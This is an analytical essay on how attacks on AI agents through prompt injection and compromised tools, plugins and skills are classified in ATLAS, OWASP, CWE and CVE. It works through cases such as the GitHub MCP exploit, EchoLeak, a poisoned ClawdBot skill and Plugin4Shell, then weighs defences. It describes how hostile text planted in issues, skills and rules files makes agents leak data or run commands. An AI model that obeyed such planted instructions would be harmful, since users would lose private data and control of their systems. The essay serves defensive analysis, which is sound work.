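On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, and the FBI has blamed North Korea. Binance published its initial findings on November 3. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the operation began in June. The hackers compromised two engineers' computers with a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then carried out the theft through a third engineer's computer. They were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first theft.

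The attack also involved an internal AI tool. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists it alongside the fake interview and a tampered developer tool. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) and *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) describe the hackers as using an AI tool, while Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) refers to "compromised internal AI tools".

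These accounts cover the start and end of the attack. The hackers got in by deceiving engineers and infecting their computers, and they did the harm by moving the cryptocurrency. If "tampered" is accurate, the developer tool was a compromised component, but it is unclear whether that tool was the software hidden in the advertisement.

They are not enough to classify the AI stage, which investigators should record as undetermined. "Used" and "compromised" could describe any of these events:

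| What the hackers may have done | Classification | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Used an engineer's account to make requests the tool normally allows | Neither | Login records, the requests and the account's permissions |
| Typed instructions that overrode the tool's own | Direct prompt injection | The context window and the resulting tool calls |
| Planted instructions in code or documents that the tool read | Indirect prompt injection | The context window and the edit history of those files |
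| Altered the tool's code | Component compromise | The installed files and a reviewed copy |
| Altered the tool's standing instructions | Both | The context window, and the old and new instructions |

The AI tool's role also depends on the order of events. If the hackers already controlled the third engineer's computer, the tool may only have helped them find information or move faster. If the tool gave them access to that computer, the theft depended on the tool. Timestamps from the tool and the computer could show whether the hackers controlled the computer before they used the tool.

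Cabral reports that Binance has rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers. A company might take these steps after any of the events in the table, so they do not help identify the cause. Rebuilding may also have destroyed evidence of the cause, unless Binance first saved the tool's logs, configuration and installed files.

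## How to record an attack in public taxonomies and vulnerability databases

An investigator who has classified an attack may need to file it in several public catalogues, because each records something different. MITRE's ATLAS describes the steps an attacker took, while OWASP's lists sort attacks by the type of risk they pose. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of software flaw, and CVE assigns a number to each publicly disclosed vulnerability. The same attack can count as prompt injection in one catalogue and as a supply-chain problem in another, even when everyone agrees on what happened.

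### Recording steps in ATLAS

ATLAS fits the step-by-step procedure most closely. MITRE divides each case study into numbered steps, and each step lists a technique, the attacker's aim and a pointer to what came next. A case can include both prompt injection and a supply-chain compromise, and the pointers show their order.

In the July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue, five techniques matter most for attacks through an agent's tools:

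| Code | Technique | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0115.002 | Publishing a poisoned agent tool | The attacker puts the tool where victims can find it |
| AML.T0010.005 | Supply-chain compromise through an agent tool | The victim installs the tool or connects to it |
| AML.T0110 | Tool poisoning | The tool's description, code or results make it act differently from its stated purpose |
| AML.T0051 | Prompt injection | The model follows the attacker's instructions |
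| AML.T0053 | Tool invocation | The attacker uses the agent to call tools |

The code for tool invocation applies whether or not anyone tampered with a tool. MITRE changed the entry's name from "LLM Plugin Compromise" in 2025, but its guardrail advice for this technique still refers to inputs that "can lead to plugin compromise". A keyword search for that phrase can therefore turn up attacks in which no plugin was compromised.

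A filing should include the ATLAS version, because MITRE changes both codes and definitions. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, in February 2026 MITRE added a technique for publishing poisoned agent tools, with the code AML.T0104. The July version drops that code and covers the technique under AML.T0115.002. However, D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, still has an entry for the old code, *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*.

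The definition of tool poisoning changed more. D3FEND also keeps an earlier version of MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* entry, which treats the technique as a way to keep long-term influence over an agent by compromising harmless tools the agent already has. Invariant Labs' adding tool was malicious from the start, so it would not have fitted that definition. The July definition covers both tools that are malicious when first published and tools that someone alters later. Anyone comparing counts from before and after July would have to recode the older cases first.

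MITRE also excludes from tool poisoning "malicious data that a benign tool faithfully retrieves", which belongs under data poisoning (AML.T0099) and indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001). It suggests that packages that only deliver conventional malware, without changing the tool's advertised operation, "may be better described" as malicious packages or software supply-chain compromise.

The limit on conventional malware could affect a large share of known malicious skills, since most of those in the *MalSkillBench* sample presented malware as a prerequisite. "Malicious package" seems the better code if a person followed the instruction to install it, but tool poisoning also fits if the agent did. Because MITRE's wording is "may be", whoever files the case can decide.

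### A poisoned skill, coded in full

One of MITRE's case studies needs all five techniques. On January 26, 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill for OpenClaw (then called ClawdBot) on the skill registry ClawdHub. The skill contained a prompt injection that made the agent run a command that contacted O'Reilly's server. O'Reilly used this access only to warn people. In the first eight hours, 16 users downloaded and ran the skill.

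Applying the July 2026 definitions to MITRE's summary of the case gives this coding:

| Step | ATLAS code | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly publishes the skill on ClawdHub | AML.T0115.002, publishing a poisoned agent tool | Preparation |
| A user installs it | AML.T0010.005, supply-chain compromise through an agent tool | Component compromise |
| The user starts a task that brings the skill into use | AML.T0011.002, user execution of a poisoned agent tool | Component compromise |
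| The model reads the hostile instruction and follows it | AML.T0110.000, poisoned definition or instructions, and AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | Both |
| The agent calls the tool that runs commands | AML.T0053, tool invocation | The resulting action |
| The command runs and contacts O'Reilly's server | AML.T0050, command and scripting interpreter | The resulting action |

The injection is indirect because O'Reilly was not the user of any of these agents. MITRE points out that O'Reilly could have delivered something harmful, but the table has no code for data theft because it lists only the steps in the attack, not possible consequences.

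The title of O'Reilly's own account calls the skill the most downloaded on the registry, but we don't know whether O'Reilly artificially raised the download count. If so, the filing should also include AML.T0111, which covers reputation inflation in the AI supply chain.

A record of the postmark-mcp attack would begin similarly but have no row for the model, because the malicious part was code. The poisoning would be listed as AML.T0110.001, which covers a tool's implementation. MITRE gives an email tool with a hidden extra recipient as an example.

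### OWASP's risk categories

OWASP maintains two lists of ten risks, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. In the 2026 list for language models, prompt injection is LLM01 and supply-chain risk is LLM04. In the list for agents, published in December 2025, "agent goal hijack" is ASI01 and supply-chain vulnerabilities are ASI04. Microsoft summarises ASI01 as redirecting an agent's goals through injected instructions or poisoned content, and ASI04 as "compromised or tampered third-party agents, tools, plugins, registries, or update channels".

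The codes in the language-model list are also ranks, so they change with each edition. According to Invicti, supply-chain risk dropped from third to fourth in 2026, and excessive agency (giving a model more power than its job needs) rose from sixth to third. "LLM03" in an incident report could therefore mean either risk, depending on the edition.

An attack that rewrites a plugin's tool description fits both categories in each list because it involves a tampered plugin and injected instructions. An investigator can assign both codes, but the codes don't preserve the order of events, whereas ATLAS does. If the tool description belongs to a skill, OWASP's Agentic Skills Top 10 is also relevant.

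OWASP (2026) has expanded the links between its language-model list and other schemes, including ATLAS and CWE, and has published a guide for moving between them. The links work better from ATLAS to OWASP than in reverse. Someone who has coded an attack step by step in ATLAS can work out which OWASP risks it involved, but a record that contains only "LLM04" doesn't show whether the supplier's code or text caused the damage.

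OWASP's own examples also need checking. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the agent list and matched several of its categories to known attacks. It gave EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack, which agrees with EchoLeak's classification as prompt injection. It gave Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse (ASI02), in which agents turn legitimate tools to destructive ends. The attacker's prompt was meant to achieve this, but it never reached a model. The only completed attack on users was an altered release, which fits ASI04 better.

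### The GitHub MCP exploit

The most disputed filing concerns a demonstration by Invariant Labs in May 2025. It used GitHub's own MCP server, which lets an agent read and edit projects on GitHub. The researchers put hostile instructions in an issue on a public project. When the project's owner asked an agent to look at the open issues, the server returned the instructions and the model followed them. The agent then read the owner's private projects through the same server and publicly posted information from them.

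Nobody had tampered with the server, and any uncompromised copy would also have passed on the issue. The attack would have failed if the model had ignored the instructions in the issue. By both checks on cause, this was prompt injection without component compromise.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues nevertheless use it as their example for ASI04, the supply-chain category, arguing that changing collections of MCP tools and agents had shown "how easily runtime components could be poisoned". Yang and colleagues similarly treat anything an agent takes in while working as part of its supply chain. There is also a practical case for this classification, because the owner had chosen to connect the server and had given it access to public and private projects together. Without that connection, a hostile issue could not have exposed anything private.

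But that argument applies to almost every successful injection against an agent with tools. EchoLeak's email also reached the model through a sound connection to company data, and OWASP put EchoLeak under ASI01. No difference between the two attacks explains the different codes. The filing also fits Microsoft's summary of ASI04 poorly, because the server was neither compromised nor tampered with, and a bug report is not a tool, plugin, registry or update channel.

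ASI01 and LLM01 are therefore the better codes for the GitHub exploit. A filing should still mention that OWASP uses the exploit as an example of ASI04, so that people searching under either category can find the filing. If the owner had given the agent far more access than its work required, LLM03:2026 (excessive agency) would be a reasonable addition.

MITRE's rules are clearer here because they separate poisoning a data source, such as a source-code repository, from poisoning the tool that retrieves the data. The hostile issue is AML.T0099, the model's response to it is AML.T0051.001, and the calls to the server are AML.T0053. Publishing the private information adds AML.T0086, which covers data theft through an agent's tools. The code for supply-chain compromise would apply only if someone had altered the server or published a fake one.

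### Choosing a weakness in CWE

A CWE entry describes what is wrong with a product, so the right choice depends on which product the record is about. Three entries are easy to confuse:

| Entry | The weakness | The product with the weakness | Mail-assistant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427 | An application builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside input from the developer's instructions | The application that assembles the context window | The host gives the model an invoice that contains a hostile instruction |
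| CWE-506 | A product contains malicious code | The component | An update to the accounting plugin changes account numbers |
| CWE-494 | A program downloads and runs code without properly checking where it came from and whether anyone has changed it | The program that installs or updates components | The host installs a plugin update that an attacker replaced on its way from the publisher |

CWE-1427 is close to David C's definition of prompt injection as a flaw in an application's design, so it fits nearly every agent that reads outside text. A record that uses it still needs to describe how the injected text reached the agent and what the agent could do.

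CWE-494 does not apply to every malicious update. The uploader of postmark-mcp published version 1.0.16 deliberately, so a check for later changes to the file would have passed. The case of Cline 2.3.0 is less clear, because an installer that accepted only releases from Cline's automated process could have rejected the manual upload. Whether the lack of such a check counts as a weakness depends on what the installer's developers had promised.

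Neither CWE-506 nor CWE-1427 clearly covers a plugin with a poisoned tool description. The plugin is malicious, but its program may be harmless, so CWE-506 applies only if "code" includes text written for a model. CWE-1427 applies to the host that mixed the tool description with other text, not to the plugin that supplied it. An investigator who must choose one entry should first decide whether the record concerns the host or the plugin, then state in the record that the malicious part was text.

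### When an attack gets a CVE number

A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a product, not an attack, so attacks that exploit the same flaw share one number. The organisations that may assign numbers first decide whether the reported behaviour is a vulnerability. Many of them are software makers, and a maker's view of its own responsibilities can determine the decision.

A vulnerability can receive a CVE number without known harm. EchoLeak has one, although Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. Microsoft's researchers also found CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents. A prompt injection could make an agent pass hostile text to a search plugin, which would then run part of it as code. Like the langchain-core flaw, this was a bug in a non-malicious component, and the CVE number identifies the bug, not the injection that could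 trigger it.

Other attacks involving injection have no CVE number because the vendors did not consider them vulnerabilities. MITRE describes how researchers at Lumia Security extracted login tokens from the memory of the desktop applications for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. An attacker with those tokens could insert prompts into the victim's conversations. Microsoft decided that the attack did not cross a security boundary that would justify a CVE. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational. Anthropic's reason was that the attacker would already need access to the user's computer.

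Makers can also disagree about the same attack. Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in the rules files that configure coding assistants. Cursor's makers considered this the user's responsibility, while GitHub began warning users about files with hidden characters. OpenClaw goes further, with a policy of rejecting reports that rely on prompt injection alone.

Fixing a vulnerability does not guarantee that it gets a CVE number. In April 2026, Microsoft researchers told Anthropic that hostile text on GitHub could make Claude Code's automated GitHub service expose secret keys. Anthropic fixed the problem six days later. MITRE's account lists the fixed version but no CVE number.

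Malicious packages usually need a different kind of record from a CVE, because there is no legitimate product to fix when a package was built to do harm. OSV's record of postmark-mcp, for example, belongs to a series for malicious packages. Amazon Q was a legitimate product with one bad release, and its CVE number let users identify the version they had to replace. Both were cases of component compromise, but a search of CVE records alone would find only Amazon Q.

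### Why prompt injection nearly disappears from incident counts

These filing rules affect the best-known ranking of AI security risks. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP's 2026 list for language models drew on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data carried about a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote by practitioners carried the rest.

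OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its top ten, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP acknowledged the attack would have missed the list on raw incidents alone. The first-place ranking is therefore evidence that practitioners worry about prompt injection, not that it happens often.

OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, because a company has nothing to disclose if it blocks a hostile email, or if its agent follows the email but lacks the access to do any damage. Still, security teams also work hard against malicious software, so the explanation holds only if they are unusually successful against injection or unusually quiet about it. Researchers could test this with companies' own logs of blocked attempts, but not with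 public databases.

Another possibility is that documented injections are mostly demonstrations. Of the 33 most recent case studies in the July version of ATLAS, MITRE lists 26 as exercises and seven as incidents. In two of the seven incidents, an attacker planted instructions for someone else's model. One was the Amazon Q case, and the other was a malware prototype containing text meant to mislead AI malware detectors, which had no effect on the models that researchers tested. However, ATLAS is a small, selected collection, and the July version has no case study of the Cline attack, in which an injection very likely succeeded.

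The way coders assign categories could also lower the count of prompt injections. OWASP's list mixes causes with effects. Prompt injection and supply-chain risk describe how an attack works. SC Media's summary of the list also includes sensitive information disclosure and misinformation, which describe what went wrong, and excessive agency, which describes how much power the system had. An injection that steals data fits at least two categories, so a coder who may choose only one might record it as sensitive information disclosure and leave it out of the injection count.

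Six attacks show how far a count can move:

| Attack | Classification by step | A defensible single OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure |
| GitHub MCP exploit | Prompt injection | Supply chain, following OWASP's agent list |
| Cline | Prompt injection, then component compromise | Supply chain |
| Poisoned ClawdBot skill | Both | Supply chain |
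| postmark-mcp | Component compromise | Supply chain |
| Amazon Q | Component compromise, with an attempted injection | Supply chain |

Of the six attacks, classified by step, four include a completed prompt injection and four include a compromised component. Assigning each attack a single category instead gives five supply-chain attacks, one disclosure and no prompt injections. Another coder could classify the first four as prompt injection and be equally consistent with the facts. The six attacks are not a random sample, so we cannot use them to estimate how many incidents OWASP's data might have lost in this way.

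The size of the effect depends on how OWASP's coders handled incidents that fit two categories. If they assigned each incident to only one, at least ten other categories must have had at least as many incidents as prompt injection. Prompt injection could then account for at most one eleventh of the 6,639 incidents, or about 600. This limit is consistent with prompt injection being rare, but also with hundreds of injections having been filed under other categories.

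Some indirect evidence supports a labelling effect. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vote and the incidents agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says they agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Someone can often assign either category from the outcome alone. Identifying an injection usually requires the context window, which victims rarely publish, so injections may be over-represented among the 1,075 incidents that OWASP could not classify.

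But labelling cannot explain the whole pattern. Misinformation was among the most common categories in the incident data, and a model can give someone false information without any attacker. A collection of AI harms will contain many such cases, so every kind of attack ranks lower. The rules for CVE numbers have a similar effect, since a vulnerability database may omit an injection that the product's maker did not accept as a flaw.

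Recoding a random sample of the incidents would help distinguish between these explanations. Coders would record cause and effect in separate fields, allow more than one cause, and mark the cause as undetermined when evidence was missing. If recoding found much more prompt injection, it had been undercounted because each incident had only one label. If prompt injection was still rare among incidents with good evidence, the explanation would have to be successful defence, missing reports or a real shortage of attacks.

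## How to choose defences once the attack is classified

Once an attack is classified, a deployer can identify which defences could have stopped it. Review, pinning, signatures and scanning deal with what someone installs, so they work against component compromise. Model training, filters and the separation of instructions from data deal with how a model treats text, so they work against prompt injection. Limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage from both kinds of attack.

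When an attack gets both labels at a single step, the deployer can prevent the harm by stopping either the bad component or the injected text. When each could do the harm alone, the deployer has to stop both.

### Review, pinning and signatures

Reviewing a component's files before installation can reveal both hostile code and hostile text. Li and colleagues consider mandatory review the most direct defence against skills with look-alike names and inflated rankings, provided reviewers can keep up with new skills.

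Reviewers can only find what exists at the time of the review. In January 2026, the security company SafeDep demonstrated a skill whose script relied on an outside package without specifying a version. The package was harmless or did not yet exist during review, but an attacker could publish a malicious version later. The script would fetch it the next time it ran, with no change to the skill's files. Similarly, the hostile instructions for the skill that Air Security advertised on Instagram appeared on an outside page after the review.

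Pinning keeps a component at the version someone reviewed. Red Hat (2026) explains, in advice on securing Claude Code plugins, that anyone who reinstalls an unpinned plugin gets whatever its repository holds at that moment. A pin to an earlier version would have kept postmark-mcp users away from the version that copied their emails. The pin has to cover the component's own dependencies too. According to Li and colleagues, pinning dependencies would have closed the gap that SafeDep found, with almost no effort from the skill's author.

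A firm cannot pin a remote MCP server or a web page, because someone else controls what they return. Pinning also delays security fixes. A firm that pinned langchain-core before December 2025 would have kept the serious bug until somebody changed the pin.

Li and colleagues propose tying a user's approval to a hash of the skill's files, so that any change requires a new approval. Because users would tire of this, they suggest asking again only when a change passes some threshold. The threshold would have to be based on behaviour rather than the size of the change, since the hostile change to postmark-mcp was one line long. Judging a change in behaviour is difficult for a skill, where the change may be a sentence of ordinary prose.

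A digital signature shows that a component came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. A provenance record also shows how the publisher built it and from what source. A provenance check could have exposed the manually uploaded release of Cline, but it would probably have passed the altered Amazon Q extension, because AWS built and released that version itself. The uploader of postmark-mcp could have signed the package with a valid key, but a registry that tied names to verified identities would have shown that the key was not Postmark's.

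### Plugin4Shell

Pinning also depends on software that enforces the pin. In September 2026, the company Air Security disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that four widely used coding agents failed to enforce pins: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

Plugin marketplaces pin a plugin by recording the fingerprint of one snapshot of its code. The agents requested that snapshot but did not check what they received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report a clean installation of the reviewed version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

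AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim only needs to have the plugin installed. The attacker also needs control of the plugin, and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists ways this can happen: a plugin author turns hostile, a maintainer's account is stolen or a repository changes hands. AIR's earlier research suggests that repositories do change hands, since it reports the hijacking of 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents, through takeovers of their repositories.

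Digital Matters found no CVE number and no advisory from any of the four vendors, so the evidence for the fixes comes from release notes and what the vendors told AIR.

| Agent | Status in late September 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16 | Anthropic's confirmation to AIR; the release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists a check on plugin versions; AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
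| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No matching entry in the changelog |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google's statement of August 4 that it is retiring the product |

A firm that relied on release notes to decide when to update Claude Code would not have known that this version mattered. GitHub documented pinned Copilot plugins as unaffected by later changes in their repositories, but AIR says it bypassed this protection. Until an agent has the fix, its deployer can restrict who may add plugin sources and check who controls the repositories that pinned plugins come from.

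Under the classification, the four agents were vulnerable, and a plugin that an attacker swaps in this way is a compromised component. The swap does not involve the model, so even a model that resisted every hostile instruction would not have prevented it.

Postmark-mcp reached its victims through a package registry in September 2025, and the ClawHub campaign of early 2026 used a skill marketplace. AIR is therefore wrong to say that work before Plugin4Shell had targeted models or agents themselves. AIR could defend its other claim, that Plugin4Shell is "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem", by saying that those were attacks, not vulnerabilities. But SafeDep had shown a weakness in how skills obtain their dependencies eight months before Plugin4Shell. Moreover, the faulty code in Plugin4Shell is in the agents themselves, which is why AIR says that no marketplace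 can fully fix it.

The narrower claim that nobody had previously shown the same pinning flaw in several major agents may be true. AIR has a commercial interest in the broader claim, since it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says in its post that customers of both were unaffected.

### What a scanner can find

A static scanner examines a component's files without running them. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents one for skills and reports which attacks it missed. The scanner scores each skill from 0 to 100 and looks for dangerous commands, unusual patterns in the data, code that sends secrets over the network, odd combinations of software libraries, and differences between what a skill declares and what it does.

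The team tested it on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones. They made 199 of the malicious skills by adding hostile material to real skills and wrote most of the others from scratch. With a threshold of 25 points, the scanner found 62% of the malicious skills, but the rate varied greatly with the type of attack:

| What the hostile part does | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sends data to an outsider | 28 | 93% |
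| Hides code inside other data | 28 | 93% |
| Runs an openly dangerous command | 29 | 83% |
| Installs a lasting backdoor | 11 | 64% |
| Runs encoded commands | 29 | 45% |
| Gives the model hostile instructions | 12 | 42% |
| Fetches and runs a remote script | 29 | 28% |
| Destroys files on the computer | 11 | 0% |

The scanner missed every file-destroying skill because the commands that delete a user's work also appear in legitimate cleanup scripts. It found five of the twelve prompt injections, and all five contained blocks of code. The scanner had nothing to detect in instructions written entirely in prose, so a clean scan is very weak evidence that a skill's text is safe.

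Some of these percentages are based on only a dozen samples. The scanner may also perform worse in use than in the test, because the team decided how to weight each kind of evidence after seeing how the test skills scored. Real attackers can also hide their work more carefully.

Chen and colleagues also ran malicious skills in a sandbox with two language models. On attacks that used code, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a threat in 69% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30%, while the scanner detected 68%. The scanner did much better than Opus on code hidden inside other data (93% against 56%) but much worse on skills that ran a compiled program (42% against 84%). The comparison between the two models is rough because they received partly different samples, and newer models may do better.

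Using both a scanner and a model makes sense. The scanner can process more than 100 skills a second and the model about one, so Chen and colleagues suggest scanning every skill, sending uncertain cases to the model, and running whatever passes in a sandbox.

### Why most alarms are false

Malicious skills are rare, so even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. The survey of 98,380 skills described earlier confirmed 157 as malicious. Suppose a scanner detects 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the others, which is better than most of the SkillsMetric results. Applied to that collection, it would produce these numbers:

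| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 149 | 8 | 157 |
| Not malicious | 1,964 | 96,259 | 98,223 |
| Total | 2,113 | 96,267 | 98,380 |

Only 149 of the 2,113 flagged skills, or about 7%, are malicious, so an investigator should not record component compromise because of a flag alone. A flag is still a reason to look more closely, because a flagged skill is about 44 times as likely to be malicious as a skill picked at random.

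The result depends on the number of malicious skills, which the survey may have undercounted. If there were ten times as many, about 44% of the flagged skills would be malicious.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. In one run of the SkillsMetric test, 63% of the flagged skills were malicious, but 12% of all the skills tested were malicious to begin with. The same run implies that the scanner wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the ordinary skills. At those rates, only about 2% of its flags in the larger survey would be correct.

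A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a reviewer with the same error rates as the scanner examined only the flagged skills, and the two made unrelated errors, the malicious share of flagged skills would rise from 7% to 78%. That assumption is optimistic. When Chen and colleagues ran their scanner on 138,133 real skills, it flagged 1.75% of them, and the highest-scoring were mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and programs for testing a network's defences. These tools contain the same commands as malware, so a second reviewer might also mistake them for malware.

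That scan covered only each skill's main instruction file, not its scripts. Chen and colleagues call the 1.75% a lower bound on the share of skills with risky content. The share of malicious skills could be lower, because many of the flags were probably false.

### Removing a component after release

Revocation means withdrawing a component that has turned out to be malicious. Revoking a skill stops new installations but does not affect existing ones, because a skill is a folder that users copy to their own computers.

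Li and colleagues describe a malicious skill that collected login keys and other credentials from developers' machines. It had passed 1.7 million installations on the skills.sh catalogue by the time Zenity exposed the campaign in early August 2026. The number of victims may be lower, since they also list ranking manipulation among the campaign's methods. The hosting platforms removed the listings and repositories within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained in other repositories, in catalogues that had mirrored the listing, and on users' machines.

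The Agent Skills standard provides no way for a publisher or marketplace to disable an installed copy of a skill. A deployer therefore needs a list of what each agent has installed and a way to remove it. If credentials were stolen, the deployer also has to replace them, because a stolen key still works after the skill is deleted.

### Training and filtering against prompt injection

Defences against prompt injection have to work on text from people the deployer did not choose, because pins and signatures do not stop a hostile email. One approach is to train the model to prioritise the user's instructions over those in outside content. Public contests are a good test of current training because entrants keep changing their attacks until one succeeds.

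*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They tried to make an agent do something harmful without the user noticing, in tasks that involved calling tools, writing code or operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

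A 0.5% success rate is low for a single email, but the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an email that fails once will often fail again. But some strategies in the contest worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios and against several families of models, so an attacker can reuse them.

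The models in that contest are now about a year old. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs a recurring contest on indirect injection with the UK AI Security Institute and major developers. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held rounds in late 2025 and in most months between April and August 2026. Regular rounds are useful because developers can train their models on published attacks, and scores on those attacks then overstate how well the models are protected.

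In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many models, attacks on undefended agents succeeded more often, averaging 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model and 15.4% according to fixed checks. The injections also disrupted ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one, according to the same judge. The two studies used different models and attacks, so the gap between 3% and 19.6% does not show whether agents have become easier or harder to attack.

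This kind of training offers little protection against a malicious skill, because the model already trusts the skill's text. Red Hat describes hostile text in an otherwise legitimate skill as "prompt injection delivered through the supply chain" and says it is the only weak point on its list with no automated defence.

Another approach is to filter content before the model reads it, though EchoLeak got past a filter of this kind. Yang and colleagues point out that a filter that uses a language model has to read the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker may be able to manipulate both. Their proposal still includes a supervising model that reviews each tool call before it takes effect. They sensibly combine it with fixed limits on what the agent may do, which still hold if an attacker manipulates the supervising model.

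### Separating the plan from the data

A more ambitious approach is to design the agent so that it does less harm if the model obeys hostile text. The best-known such design, CaMeL (2025), develops Willison's April 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted content. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call and in what order. A quarantined model processes the untrusted data but cannot change the program.

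In the mail assistant, the planning model would receive the employee's request to enter the week's invoices, but not the invoices themselves. The program it writes would fetch the messages, have the quarantined model extract the supplier, amount and account number from each, and pass those values to the accounting plugin. If an invoice contained an instruction to forward the firm's mail to a stranger, the assistant would not do so, because the program has no step for forwarding mail.

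The invoice could still supply a false account number, because the program has to get the number from somewhere. CaMeL therefore also has policies, rules about which data may go to which tool. The firm could, for example, allow payments only to accounts it already has on file.

Most of CaMeL's loss of usefulness comes from its policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler methods, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. Those methods were marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request after it, and limiting the tools available for a task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports less favourable results from rerunning CaMeL. Some injections succeeded when the policy checks were off. Turning them on blocked every attack, but CaMeL's usefulness collapsed.

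These findings are compatible if the loss of usefulness depends on how strict the policies are and how well the planning model writes programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this loss will shrink as models improve. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a newer design, RANDORI, had near-perfect security and was as useful as an undefended agent. A rerun by another team, like the one done for CaMeL, would be a good test of that result.

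Some tasks defeat the separation because the user asks the agent to let outside content decide what it does. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model responded with a program that would call whichever tool the file named, so the file's author gained control over the agent. Another task lets a document determine a payment, which CaMeL is not designed to prevent. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds the same unsolved cases in four independent systems and treats them as a limit of the whole approach.

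This limit matches the boundary between prompt injection and invoice fraud. A firm that pays invoices as written needs a business rule, such as confirming new account numbers by phone.

When one agent passes its results to another, the second agent's planning model may treat them as a user's request, so an injection can spread between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to groups of agents to prevent this. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to the design so that software can check a plan before it runs. For example, a firm could require that approval always come before payment.

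None of these designs is meant to defend against a malicious plugin. The planning model needs a description of each tool, so a hostile description could influence the plan. The plugin's code could also change the account number after receiving it, even if the program runs exactly as planned.

### Breaking up a dangerous combination

A deployer can also limit the harm from prompt injection without changing the model. An agent can leak secrets for an attacker if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, even if the model obeys the attacker.

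In the GitHub exploit, restricting the agent to one project at a time would have put the private data out of its reach. In EchoLeak, reliably blocking contact with outside addresses would have kept the data inside the company.

The drawback is that many useful agents need all three. The mail assistant reads strangers' invoices, knows the firm's accounts and sends email. The firm could split the work between agents so that the one reading invoices cannot send anything, or it could let the assistant email only addresses already in the firm's records.

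This rule addresses data theft. It does not prevent malicious instructions in an invoice from making the agent redirect a payment or delete a record, since neither requires private data to leave the firm. It also does little about malicious code in a component, because that code may have its own network connection. For example, turning off the mail assistant's email tool would not stop a compromised accounting plugin from uploading files.

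### Limiting damage from either kind of attack

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its work requires. The accounting plugin in the mail assistant runs with all of the bookkeeper's access. If it had its own account that could record bills but not open other files, an attacker would gain less access through either a hostile update or a hostile invoice. Products often make this difficult. According to Red Hat, Claude Code plugins inherit all of the user's permissions and do not run in a sandbox.

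Permissions also have to cover what systems share, such as the cache that linked Cline's bug-sorting job to its release job.

A sandbox enforces such limits while code runs. The GIF converter in the Cato CTRL demonstration had to download its ransomware, so a sandbox without network access would have stopped it. Li and colleagues point out that sandboxing suits some skills better than others. A skill that edits documents anywhere on a computer, for example, needs broad access to files. Skills also do not have to declare what access they need, so neither users nor auditing tools can tell whether a sandbox is strict enough.

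A sandbox cannot detect an action's purpose either. Yang and colleagues note that an operating system can block a forbidden deletion but cannot detect when a permitted one serves an attacker.

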